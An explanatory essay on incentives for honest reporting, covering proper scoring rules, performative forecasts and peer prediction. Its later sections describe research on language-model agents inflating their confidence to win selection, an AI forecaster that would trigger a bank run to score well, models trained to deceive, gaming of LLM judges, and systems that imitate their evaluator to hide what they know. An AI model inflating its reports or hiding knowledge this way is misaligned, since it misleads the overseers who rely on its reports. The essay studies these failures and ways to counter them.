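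The deduction might make the analyst refuse the job, because if he thinks she will invest anyway, he can say nothing and keep his commission. The full quadratic payment is worth at least 75 to him, so he would still take part, but a much smaller one might not persuade him. In that case she could pay him 4 extra when she doesn't invest and deduct nothing when she does. The decision still doesn't affect his income, and he never does worse by taking part. As Boutilier points out, this is worthwhile only if the expert's stake is small compared with the principal's, or if they mostly want the same decisions.

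She also has to know the size of the stake. Suppose she knows only that the commission is between 3 and 5, and she deducts 4. If it is really 5, a stake of 1 remains, and analysts with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.8 report 0.8. More generally, Boutilier proves that if she knows each of the expert's stakes to within a range of width δ, and always deducts the amount at the same relative position in the range, he can't gain more than δ by misreporting.

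The remaining lies are also less harmful, because they occur near the belief at which she is indifferent. With the leftover stake of 1, a mistaken investment loses her at most 10 on average, compared with 20 before.

Boutilier therefore suggests bending the reward curve most sharply near the beliefs where the decision changes. At the extreme, this gives the V-shaped reward again, with its tip at 0.8. The analyst chooses between a reward of 100 if the project fails and a reward of 25 if it succeeds, and the investor invests if he picks the second. At a belief of 0.7, the wrong choice lowers his expected reward by 12.5, while overstating his belief by 0.1 under the quadratic rule lowers it by 1. Even if the investor deducts nothing for the commission, the analyst chooses wrongly only if his belief is between 0.768 and 0.8.

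### A report that is both scored and used for approval

Sometimes the principal can't adjust the payment, because someone else sets the score or because she can't deduct the stake. She can still choose which reports to approve. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies this case. Its main example is an AI system that reports how confident it is that an action will succeed. A score rewards the system for accuracy, and the same report determines whether it may act without a human's approval.

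In their model, the agent receives β times a proper score plus γ times the probability of approval. The value of approval, γ, is fixed, whether or not the approved action succeeds. Both of our examples fit this model. In the commission example, β is 100, γ is 4, and the investor approves every report of at least 0.8. In the example where optimism brings in business, γ is 20 and the probability of approval is r.

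If the price of the investment falls from 80 to 60, the investor breaks even at a belief of 0.6. If she then invests whenever the report is at least 0.6, every analyst with a belief above 0.4 will report at least 0.6. But if she still requires a report of at least 0.8, the analysts who meet that requirement will, as before, be those with beliefs above 0.6. These are exactly the ones she wants, so she can sort the analysts correctly even though many of them exaggerate.

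Under the quadratic rule, the right bar is the break-even belief plus √(γ/β), which here is 0.6 + 0.2. An analyst who believes exactly 0.6 would lose 4 in score by reporting high enough to reach the bar, so the commission gives him no reason to exaggerate. The bar depends on the scoring rule. With the same β and γ, it would be about 0.73 under the logarithmic rule with natural logarithms. The bar doesn't depend on how common each belief is, so she can set it without knowing what most analysts think.

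She cannot both sort analysts correctly and get honest reports from all of them here. She wants to approve everyone above 0.6 and nobody below, but if approval jumped at a report of 0.6, analysts just below would lie to get it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best approval rule is never *affine* (a straight line when plotted against the report). Approving a report of r with probability r is affine. It shifts most reports by the same 0.1, which she can correct, but it also gives an analyst who believes 0.3 a 40% chance of approval. Any rule that sorts correctly makes everyone whose belief is between 0.6 and 0.8 overstate it.

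The investor could let the chance of approval rise steadily from zero at a report of 0.7 to certainty at 0.8, and still sort everyone correctly. If it rose more gradually, analysts just above 0.6 would report too low to be certain of approval, and would sometimes be rejected. The resulting loss would be small at first, growing with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

She does need to know what approval is worth to the agent. If it were worth 9 instead of 4, everyone above 0.5 would reach the bar. If it were worth more than 16, even a bar of 1 would let in people below 0.6. The reports can also mislead others, because someone who reads "0.8" without knowing about the commission will be too optimistic. Boutilier's deduction would give readers honest numbers, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that it wouldn't improve the approvals when a suitable bar exists.

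### Language models that compete to be selected

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether language models overstate their confidence when a high report gets them selected. For each of 200 web-search queries, six agents built on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models each had a candidate answer, and a coordinator selected the two agents that stated the highest confidence. The researchers recorded each agent's initial confidence, then told it how selection and accuracy would be rewarded and asked it to report again.

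When agents were rewarded only for selection, their average confidence was 0.218 higher than in a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a quadratic score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. We would expect this from the commission example, since an agent just below the cutoff loses little by overstating its confidence.

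Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that computed the expected payoff of each possible report without pointing out the best one. They compared the uncompensated score with Boutilier's compensation and with a new rule of their own. The new rule also credits each agent for the verified value of its answer and charges it for any value the other agents lose because of its selection.

| Payment rule, with the payoff tool | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff | Selections matching initial confidence |
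|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score, no compensation | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Boutilier's compensation | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| The new rule | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The uncompensated score did worse with the tool than without it, as expected if the tool helped the agents find a profitable exaggeration. The compensated rules did well because honest reports earned higher payoffs under them. I think this is good evidence that the agents responded to the payoffs they were shown, but weaker evidence about what they believed. The initial confidence is only what the agents stated, and even the neutral repeat differed from it by 0.185 on average.

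Both compensated rules make honesty optimal for an agent that calculates perfectly, but under the new rule an agent loses more by telling a lie that changes the selection, 0.65 on average instead of 0.34. In a simulation with slightly noisy calculations, the new rule reduced mistaken selections from 18.6% to 11.2%. When the platform misjudged the value of selection by 5%, the new rule still produced the right selection in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% under Boutilier's rule.

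As with spot checks on students' marking, the platform doesn't have to audit every answer if it scales up the outcome-based payments to match. But with a 10% chance of auditing each answer, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as under full auditing in the web-search task, and 30 times as high in a second task, diagnosing database faults. In more than half the rounds, the platform audited nobody.

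### When only the chosen option gets a score

We assumed at the start that the project goes ahead with or without the investor's money. Suppose instead that she can fund either project A or project B, and that the project she doesn't fund never happens. She asks the analyst for both probabilities, funds the project with the higher reported probability, and pays him the quadratic score for that project.

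The analyst believes that A has a 0.6 chance of success and B a 0.1 chance. If he reports honestly, she funds A and his expected score is 76. But B is easier to predict, because it is very likely to fail. If he reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, she funds B and his expected score is 91. His lie about A doesn't lower his score, since nobody will ever find out how A would have done. He has no commission or other stake in either project, so the score alone gives him a reason to steer her towards the worse one.

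Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 and found a repair for an investor who always picks the likelier success. In our example, she can deduct 100 from his pay after any failure:

| Project funded | His belief | Expected quadratic pay | With 100 deducted after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 76 | 36 |
| B | 0.1 | 91 | 1 |

The deduction is the same for every report, so he still has a reason to be honest about whichever project she funds. But he now also wants her to fund the better one.

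He still has no incentive to report honestly on the rejected project, because reporting 0.5 for B instead of 0.1 would change neither her choice nor his pay. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the reports fully determine the choice, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly best.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, get round this by leaving the choice partly to chance. In a simple version of their method, the investor proceeds as follows:

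1. She announces that she will fund the project with the higher report with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05.
2. The analyst reports a probability for each.
3. A random draw decides which project she funds.
4. She observes the outcome, works out the quadratic score for that project, and divides it by the probability with which she chose it.

The analyst receives A's score divided by 0.95 in 95% of cases, and B's score divided by 0.05 in the other 5%. The probabilities cancel, so his expected pay is the sum of the two expected scores. This sum doesn't depend on which project she is likely to fund, so he can't gain by steering her, and lying about either project lowers his expected pay. Chen and Kash characterise all the proper rules for any way of choosing, and prove that a strictly proper one exists whenever every option always has some chance of being chosen.

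This means the investor sometimes funds the worse project. If each project costs 50 and returns 100 after a success, A makes 10 on average and B loses 40, so funding B instead of A one time in twenty costs her 2.5 on average. She could cut this to 0.5 by funding B one time in a hundred, but she would then have to divide B's score by 0.01 and might owe the analyst 10,000. If she scaled all the payments down to keep them below 100, misreporting by 0.1 would cost him only 0.01 on average. She must also fund B whenever the draw selects it, even though she has just learned that it is the worse project. If the analyst expects her to back out, he no longer has a reason to be honest about B.

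The problem gets worse with several experts. Suppose they trade in a market that pays each one for improving the forecast, and the current forecasts are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. One trader believes the correct forecasts are 0.8 for A and 0.75 for B. Correcting B to 0.75 earns the trader nothing, because the investor will fund A and never score the forecast for B. But if the trader raises B to 0.81, the investor funds B, and the trader expects to gain about 20 on the 100-point scale. Nobody who shares the trader's beliefs then gains by correcting the forecast, so the investor funds the worse project.

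Dividing each trader's payment by the final probability of the chosen option also solves this, because the probabilities cancel in the same way. *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) returns to the problem with the example of a company that must choose between solar and wind energy. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, Chen and colleagues established that the decision rules that preserve honesty in such markets are those that give every option a positive probability.

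### When the report changes what it predicts

An analyst may be able to influence the outcome after he reports. If he reports 0.25 under the quadratic rule, he earns 50 more if the project fails than if it succeeds, so he has a reason to help it fail. Deducting 100 after every failure removes this reason, because he then never earns more from a failure than from a success. Chen and Kash cite work by Shi, Conitzer and Guo on similar rules for employees who bet on a launch date and could delay the launch.

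A public forecast can change the outcome without any further action by the forecaster. A forecast that affects what it predicts is *performative*. Suppose the analyst reports a probability of success r, and other investors respond by funding the project, so that its chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5r. A report of 0.6 is self-consistent, since it makes the chance exactly 0.6. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a *fixed point* and use it as their standard of honesty.

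The fixed point isn't the report that pays best:

| Report | Chance of success | Expected squared error | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 70 |
| 0.6 (self-consistent) | 0.6 | 0.24 | 76 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 78 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 80 |

The analyst reports 1, although he knows that doing so makes the chance only 0.8. If he reports r and the chance is p, his expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Raising his report from 0.6 to 1 increases the second term from 0 to 0.04, because the report no longer matches the chance. But it lowers the first term from 0.24 to 0.16, because the outcome is easier to predict, so his total expected error falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

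This happens with other rules and other kinds of influence too. At a fixed point, a small change in the report barely affects its accuracy, but it does shift the chance of success, and with it an accurate forecaster's expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is some form of influence under which the best report is not a fixed point, even when the influence is so weak that only one fixed point exists. Under mild conditions, if we pick a smooth influence at random, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero (leaving aside reports of complete certainty).

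The example of a bank run shows how much harm this could do. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example's formula, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Under the quadratic rule, however, the forecast with the highest expected score is 1, which makes the chance of a run about 95%. A system that maximised its score would start the run because a near-certain run is easy to predict.

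Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on how wrong the best report can be. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the error is at most half the strength of the report's influence, which is how far the outcome's chance moves per unit change in the report. In our example, the limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2. In simulations with two outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

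If there are two outcomes and the investor knows a limit on the strength of the influence, she can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a different scoring rule. The error is at most the strength of the influence times the ratio of the reward curve G's slope to its curvature. An exponential curve keeps that ratio small everywhere. If the slope of G at q is e^(50q), the analyst's best report in our example is 0.62, and the chance of success is then 0.61.

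But the penalties under this rule are very uneven. A small misreport costs the forecaster about 4,000 times as much at a belief of 2/3 as at 1/2, so an investor who could just afford the rule's incentives at 2/3 would offer almost nothing for accuracy at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing between fixed points. In the bank example, a forecaster paid according to a rising exponential curve would prefer a forecast near 0.9.

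With three or more outcomes, even this remedy is unavailable. No proper rule can keep the error below a certain size for every influence of a given strength. When the influence is weak, that minimum error is roughly proportional to the influence's strength.

Another approach is to change what the forecaster maximises. Suppose a training procedure adjusts a system's report to fit the outcomes that the last report produced, and ignores the effect of the new one. Starting from 1, the reports in our example go to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625, and approach 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a procedure leads to a fixed point under suitable conditions, including a limit on how strongly the report influences the outcome. The procedure wouldn't work on an analyst who can foresee the effect of his own report. They also show that a market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point if each trader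 has little weight in it, because no trader can then change the outcome much.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes. For example, a subpoena might reveal whether a financial institution has misreported an important figure. Strictly proper scoring rules still fail to deter manipulation, but a simple class of other rules does deter it. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the result covers only particular forms of influence.

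They note that most earlier work on AI forecasters tries to avoid the influence altogether, for instance by asking for a forecast of a world that the report can't affect. Our investor could seal some reports at random and pay the analyst only for those. A sealed report can't attract other investors, so the ordinary proof of honesty applies again. But she then learns the project's chance of success when nobody sees the forecast, which may be of little use to her if she means to publish it.

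## What if nobody can check the truth?

Every payment so far has depended on an observable outcome, usually the success or failure of a project. Often no suitable outcome exists. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes several cases. A product's quality may have no objective measure, or only its owners may know how often it breaks down. The outcome may come too late to motivate anyone today. A rater may also control the outcome, as when a member of an admissions committee predicts that a student will be rejected and then vetoes the application.

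Their solution is *peer prediction*, which scores one agent's report against another agent's report.

### Scoring one rater against another

Suppose the investor wants to know whether a product is good before she backs its maker, so she asks Anna and Ben to try it. The product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of them independently gets the right impression with probability 0.8. After a good impression, Anna thinks the product is good with probability 0.8. The chance that Ben's impression is also good is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. After a bad impression it is 0.32. Peer prediction uses these two figures:

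1. Anna and Ben each report "good" or "bad" without seeing the other's report.
2. The investor converts Anna's report into a forecast that Ben will say "good". The forecast is 0.68 if she said "good" and 0.32 if she said "bad".
3. The investor scores this forecast against what Ben said, using a strictly proper rule, and pays Anna the score.
4. She pays Ben in the same way, using Anna's report as the outcome.

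Suppose Anna's impression is good and Ben reports honestly. Under the quadratic rule with a top payment of 100, she expects to receive 78.24 if she says "good" and 65.28 if she says "bad". Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither rater gains by changing strategy if the other doesn't. Miller and colleagues prove this for any strictly proper rule, as long as different impressions imply different forecasts of the other rater's report. Anna doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the investor to calculate correctly.

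Paying raters for agreement would also work in this example, but it fails when one answer is likely whatever the rater experienced. In Miller and colleagues' example, a good product impresses 85% of raters and a bad one 45%. A disappointed rater still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater will be impressed, so if she were paid for agreement, she would say "good". Under peer prediction with the logarithmic rule, her expected score is −0.69 for an honest report, which is better than the −0.75 for a false one.

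Anna also has a reason to try the product. If she skips the trial and says "good" or "bad" anyway, she expects 71.76, which is 6.48 less than she expects if she tries it. If the investor could observe the product's quality and score the same two reports against it, the trial would gain Anna 18. Ben's report is a noisy substitute for the truth, so the investor has to make the payments nearly three times as large to motivate the same effort.

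The investor must know how common good products are and how reliable the raters' impressions are. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings.

### Everyone says "good"

Suppose Anna and Ben call every product good without trying any of them. When one rater says "good", the investor forecasts a 0.68 chance that the other will too. The other always does, so each rater earns 89.76. A rater who switched to "bad" would earn only 53.76, so this is also an equilibrium. The investor learns nothing about the products, but the raters earn more than they would by working and reporting honestly.

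Changing the payments doesn't help. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2005 result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that, with two raters, two possible answers and one product, every scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. In our example, honesty can be strictly best for Anna whichever impression she has only if matching Ben always pays her more than contradicting him. Honest raters contradict each other 32% of the time, and then they get the lower payments. They can avoid those payments if both always give the answer that pays more when it matches.

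Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's partner at random after the reports are in. This makes it harder to collude with a particular person, but raters can still all agree to report "good", whoever their partners turn out to be. They also suggest paying each rater their own score minus someone else's. As in Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme, the group as a whole then can't gain by colluding or by being honest.

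### Paying for more agreement than usual

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, avoid the problem by asking about several products. Feng, Yu and Chen's *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) gives a compact payment rule of this kind. Anna and Ben both rate two products. Anna earns 100 if her report on the second product matches Ben's report on that product, and loses 100 if it matches his report on the first.

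If both are honest, their reports match 68% of the time on the same product and 50% of the time on different products, so Anna earns 18 on average. If both call everything good, she always gains 100 for matching Ben on the same product and loses 100 for matching him on different ones, so she earns nothing. Any report that ignores the product earns zero on average, because it is as likely to match Ben's report on one product as his report on another.

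The raters must not know which comparison is for the bonus and which is for the penalty. If they did, they could both call the first product bad and the second good, and collect 100 every time. Shnayder and colleagues therefore use at least three tasks and choose the comparisons at random.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, with two possible answers, working hard and reporting honestly is the best-paid equilibrium, even when raters differ in ability. Raters who all swap "good" and "bad" earn the same, but they have no reason to do so. The principal needs to know only rough limits on how common each answer is, and the raters need only do better than chance when they try.

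The idle equilibrium still exists. If Ben calls everything good, Anna earns zero whatever she does, so she won't work either. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that this equilibrium disappears if there is any chance, however small, that a trusted person who works and reports honestly has also rated the product. If Anna has a one-in-ten chance of being compared with such a person, trying the product raises her expected payment by 1.8 even when everyone else is idle. The payments have to be large enough for this increase to cover her effort.

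Risk aversion can also make idleness attractive. An honest rater gains 100 with probability 0.34, loses 100 with probability 0.16 and otherwise gets nothing, while raters who praise everything get nothing for certain. If the investor adds 100 to every payment to avoid fines, raters with the square-root utility from the earlier section prefer the sure 100 to the honest gamble. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for schemes in which honest raters are at least as likely to reach any given score as they would be with any other strategy. Under such a scheme, no rater can do better by abandoning honesty while the others are honest, whatever their attitude to risk, but all the raters could still choose the safe option together.

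### Grades instead of yes or no

With more than two possible answers, raters can gain by blurring them. Suppose Anna and Ben grade products as poor, fair or good, and their honest grades fall as follows:

| | Ben: poor | Ben: fair | Ben: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: poor | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Anna: fair | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Anna: good | 3% | 6% | 31% |

When the two raters report honestly, they agree 58% of the time about the same product and 34% of the time about different products, so they earn the difference, 24. If they both call every fair product poor, these figures rise to 82% and 52%, and they earn 30.

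Shnayder and colleagues remove this temptation with the *correlated agreement* mechanism, which counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often on the same product than on different ones. Poor and fair occur together in 12% of cases on the same product and 9% on different ones, so they count as a match, and honesty now earns 30 too. Shnayder and colleagues call the mechanism *informed truthful*, meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and anyone who ignores the product earns less.

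In our example, honesty only ties with blurring, so the raters have no reason to tell poor from fair. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the mechanism makes honesty strictly best if no two grades match the same set of grades. Our example doesn't meet this condition, because poor and fair each match both poor and fair.

Shnayder and colleagues examined how often this matters in 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave each other's work. Paying for exact agreement would be safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more than three. Correlated agreement would give students a reason to distinguish every grade on roughly half the questions.

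The principal only needs to know which grades go together, and with enough tasks she can estimate this from the reports. Raters can't gain much by influencing the estimate, because they are paid most when it is correct. The number of tasks she needs grows with the cube of the number of grades, so five grades require nearly five times as many tasks as three.

The payments of 18 and 30 also measure *mutual information*, which is how much one rater's report reveals about the other's. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck built a family of payment schemes on this idea. The schemes rely on the *data-processing inequality*, the theorem that altering a report without learning anything new can't make it more informative about someone else's. Lying, blurring and idling therefore can't raise the payment. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) reports a mechanism that allows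 any pattern of correlation between the answers.

However, it needs many tasks. Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) describes a mechanism that needs only a fixed number and makes honesty a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do.

### Asking what everyone else will say

A principal with only one question to ask can use the psychologist Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004). Each person gives an answer and predicts how many people will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted.

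Suppose a very large number of people try our product, and it is good. Then 80% have a good impression and say so. They predict that 68% of people will say "good", while the other 20% predict that 32% will. The average prediction (a geometric mean) is about 58% for "good", below the actual 80%, and about 37% for "bad", above the actual 20%. The payment for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, which is 0.31 for "good" and −0.62 for "bad". If the product is bad, these two payments swap. After a good impression, Anna expects 0.13 from saying "good" and −0.43 from saying "bad".

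If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the ratio is 1 and the payment is zero. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. In this example, honest raters lose 0.13 on the second payment if it counts as much as the first, so the principal should give it less weight.

Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the method's guarantees require the number of people to grow without limit. A later version by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes works with small groups, but people then earn the highest possible reward if they all give praise. Shnayder and colleagues object, more practically, that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and that forms asking for them are awkward to design.

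| Method | What the principal must know | Tasks and raters | Is honesty the best-paid equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | How common each impression is, and how impressions are related | One task, a few raters | No |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Rough limits on how common each answer is | A few tasks, two raters | Yes, with two possible answers |
| Shnayder and colleagues | Which answers go together | Three tasks, two raters | Yes, but blurred answers may tie |
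| Shnayder and colleagues, learning from reports | Nothing in advance | Many tasks, two raters | Very nearly |
| Kong and Schoenebeck | Nothing in advance | Many tasks, two raters | Yes |
| Prelec | Nothing in advance | One task, very many raters | Yes |
| Witkowski and Parkes | Nothing in advance | One task, a few raters | No |

### Cheap cues and spot checks

Even where honesty beats every strategy in the model, raters may coordinate on something the model leaves out. Suppose half the products come in blue boxes and half in red, and the colour has nothing to do with quality. If Anna and Ben say "good" whenever the box is blue, they always agree about the same product, and agree about different ones half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, they earn 50 for glancing at a box and 18 for trying the product. The scheme pays them for having information in common, whether or not the investor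 wants that information.

Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to Gao and colleagues (2016), who suggest checking a random fraction of reports against the truth instead. If the investor can test one product in ten herself, she compares Anna's reports on those products with her own findings, again subtracting the agreement between different products. An honest report then earns 30 on average, and a report based on the box earns nothing.

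Adding these checks to the peer payments isn't enough. If Ben judges the product by its box, Anna expects 45 for doing the same and 3 for trying the product. The investor does better by paying a flat fee for the nine products in ten that she doesn't test. Anna then still gains 3 by trying the product but nothing by looking at the box.

Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that doing enough random checks to motivate people wastes a lot of effort. As with the earlier audits, scaling up the payments lets the investor check less often but makes pay more variable. Checking also requires her to find out the truth about some products, which is impossible if quality is a matter of taste.

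### Do people find the uninformative equilibrium?

Shnayder and colleagues report conflicting experimental evidence on whether the existence of several equilibria matters in practice. They find Gao and colleagues' 2014 experiment compelling evidence that it does. Faltings and colleagues found no such problem in a study the same year, but their participants had many possible answers to choose from, which made it harder to settle on the same one without discussion.

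A simulation by Shnayder and some of the same colleagues supports the same conclusion as Gao's experiment. When simulated agents gradually adopted whatever had paid well, honesty was much more stable under schemes that made it the best-paid strategy. This is evidence for the designs that subtract background agreement, though the agents weren't people. The online course grades don't settle the matter, because they show how honest grades might be related, not what students would do if they were rewarded for agreeing.

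### Language models as raters

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models that may know more than whoever is evaluating them. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read is scored by the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

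In our example, Anna's report of "good" raises the expert's probability that Ben will say "good" from 0.5 to 0.68. She earns 0.31 if he does and loses 0.45 if he doesn't, so she earns about 0.07 on average.

Qiu and colleagues tested this as a training signal. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than retraining on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters. The 37,079 questions had known answers, but the researchers used those answers only to measure accuracy.

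They then compared models told to be honest with copies told to deceive. When the models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge's grades predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer-prediction scores still predicted honesty when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

These results are encouraging, but they cover models that deceive separately. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward for participants, assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that the experts are also rewarded for good predictions. If everyone said "good", an expert rewarded this way would learn to expect it, and the answers would earn no reward. Without retraining, the expert would keep its forecasts of 0.5 and 0.68 and give a reward of 0.31 every time. Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. Copies of one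 model might also make the same mistakes without colluding, and their answers would then predict each other as well as if they shared knowledge.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) also uses language models as raters, and assumes that they form an impression without effort. This removes half of the investor's original problem, which was to get the agent to work hard as well as report honestly.

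### Scoring a written assessment

An analyst often writes several pages instead of choosing a grade. The investor could ask a language model to mark them, or she could measure how much they reveal about another analyst's report on the same project. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions.

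They put each scoring method through three tests:

1. Its scores should agree with human ratings.
2. Its scores should fall when a text loses information. For instance, the researchers delete every other sentence, or rewrite a review of a paper using only the paper's abstract.
3. Its scores shouldn't rise when a text changes without gaining information. The researchers add empty filler, have a language model polish the style, or make every claim more extreme.

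Language models acting as judges agreed best with the human ratings, but manipulation could raise the scores they gave. Methods based on mutual information resisted manipulation much better. The most robust was a new method that breaks each text into separate statements and measures how much information they share with the statements in a reference text.

Some of these methods also compare the text with a reference for an unrelated task, so that a phrase that would fit any project adds little to the score. Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction has the same purpose. The data-processing inequality explains why filler shouldn't help either, but it applies to the true mutual information, which these methods can only estimate. A method passes the third test if the researchers find no statistically significant rise in its scores, so a pass doesn't rule out a small rise or a trick that nobody tried.

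An investor who only wants to rank texts written in good faith may still prefer the judge. But once pay depends on the score, the analyst has a reason to look for anything that raises it. The judge's agreement with human ratings of ordinary texts is weak evidence that it will accurately score texts written under that incentive.

### What only the agent knows

Peer prediction can reward an agent for concealing knowledge that no peer shares. Suppose Anna discovers a hidden defect in a product that otherwise seems fine. Ben can't detect the defect, so she expects him to say "good" with probability 0.8. Under the original peer-prediction scheme, her expected reward is 82.56 if she says "good" and 60.96 if she says "bad".

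Miller and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an economist on a review panel can guess what the computer scientists will think. They advise asking about each aspect separately, so that raters leave out nothing that would help to predict the next report. Qiu and colleagues note that a well-informed answer can help to predict worse ones, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Anna could therefore be paid for reporting that the product will seem fine to others, but she would still earn nothing for revealing the defect.

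Developers face this problem when they train an AI system that knows more than they do. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named it *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. The aim is to get a system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things the developers can't observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee such honesty.

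Suppose developers train a system to classify company accounts as fraudulent or clean. An auditor examines each set of accounts, and the system gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the auditor's best guess and 0 otherwise. Training could produce a system that reports the answer it rates most likely to be true, or one that predicts the auditor's answer. If both are capable and the auditor is always right during training, they give the same answers and so get the same reward. They differ only later, when a fraud is too subtle for the auditor to notice and the first system reports it but the second classifies the accounts as clean.

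Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most probable. A system that is capable enough and has enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding correct answers does reward honesty wherever the developers can check. The impossibility theorem concerns what happens elsewhere. It makes three main assumptions:

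- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess, which can depend only on what the evaluator observes.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training, but would make some in other situations.
- The training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training.

When nobody can check the truth, training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of reporting honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, imitating the evaluator earns more reward than honesty, so every system fully capable of maximising the reward will do it.

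The main theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but doesn't give its probability. That depends heavily on the third assumption, since a real training method might favour honest systems over imitators, or the reverse. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. Friedl and colleagues expect further difficulties when the developers and the system use different concepts, because an honest answer is hard to define if the question refers to something missing from the system's model of the world.

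The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty still holds, but it applies only when there is an outcome to score the report against. High scores on other questions are equally consistent with an honest system and an imitator, so developers need evidence beyond the answers to tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on methods that examine a system's internal workings and use the findings as feedback, but they don't offer a solution.
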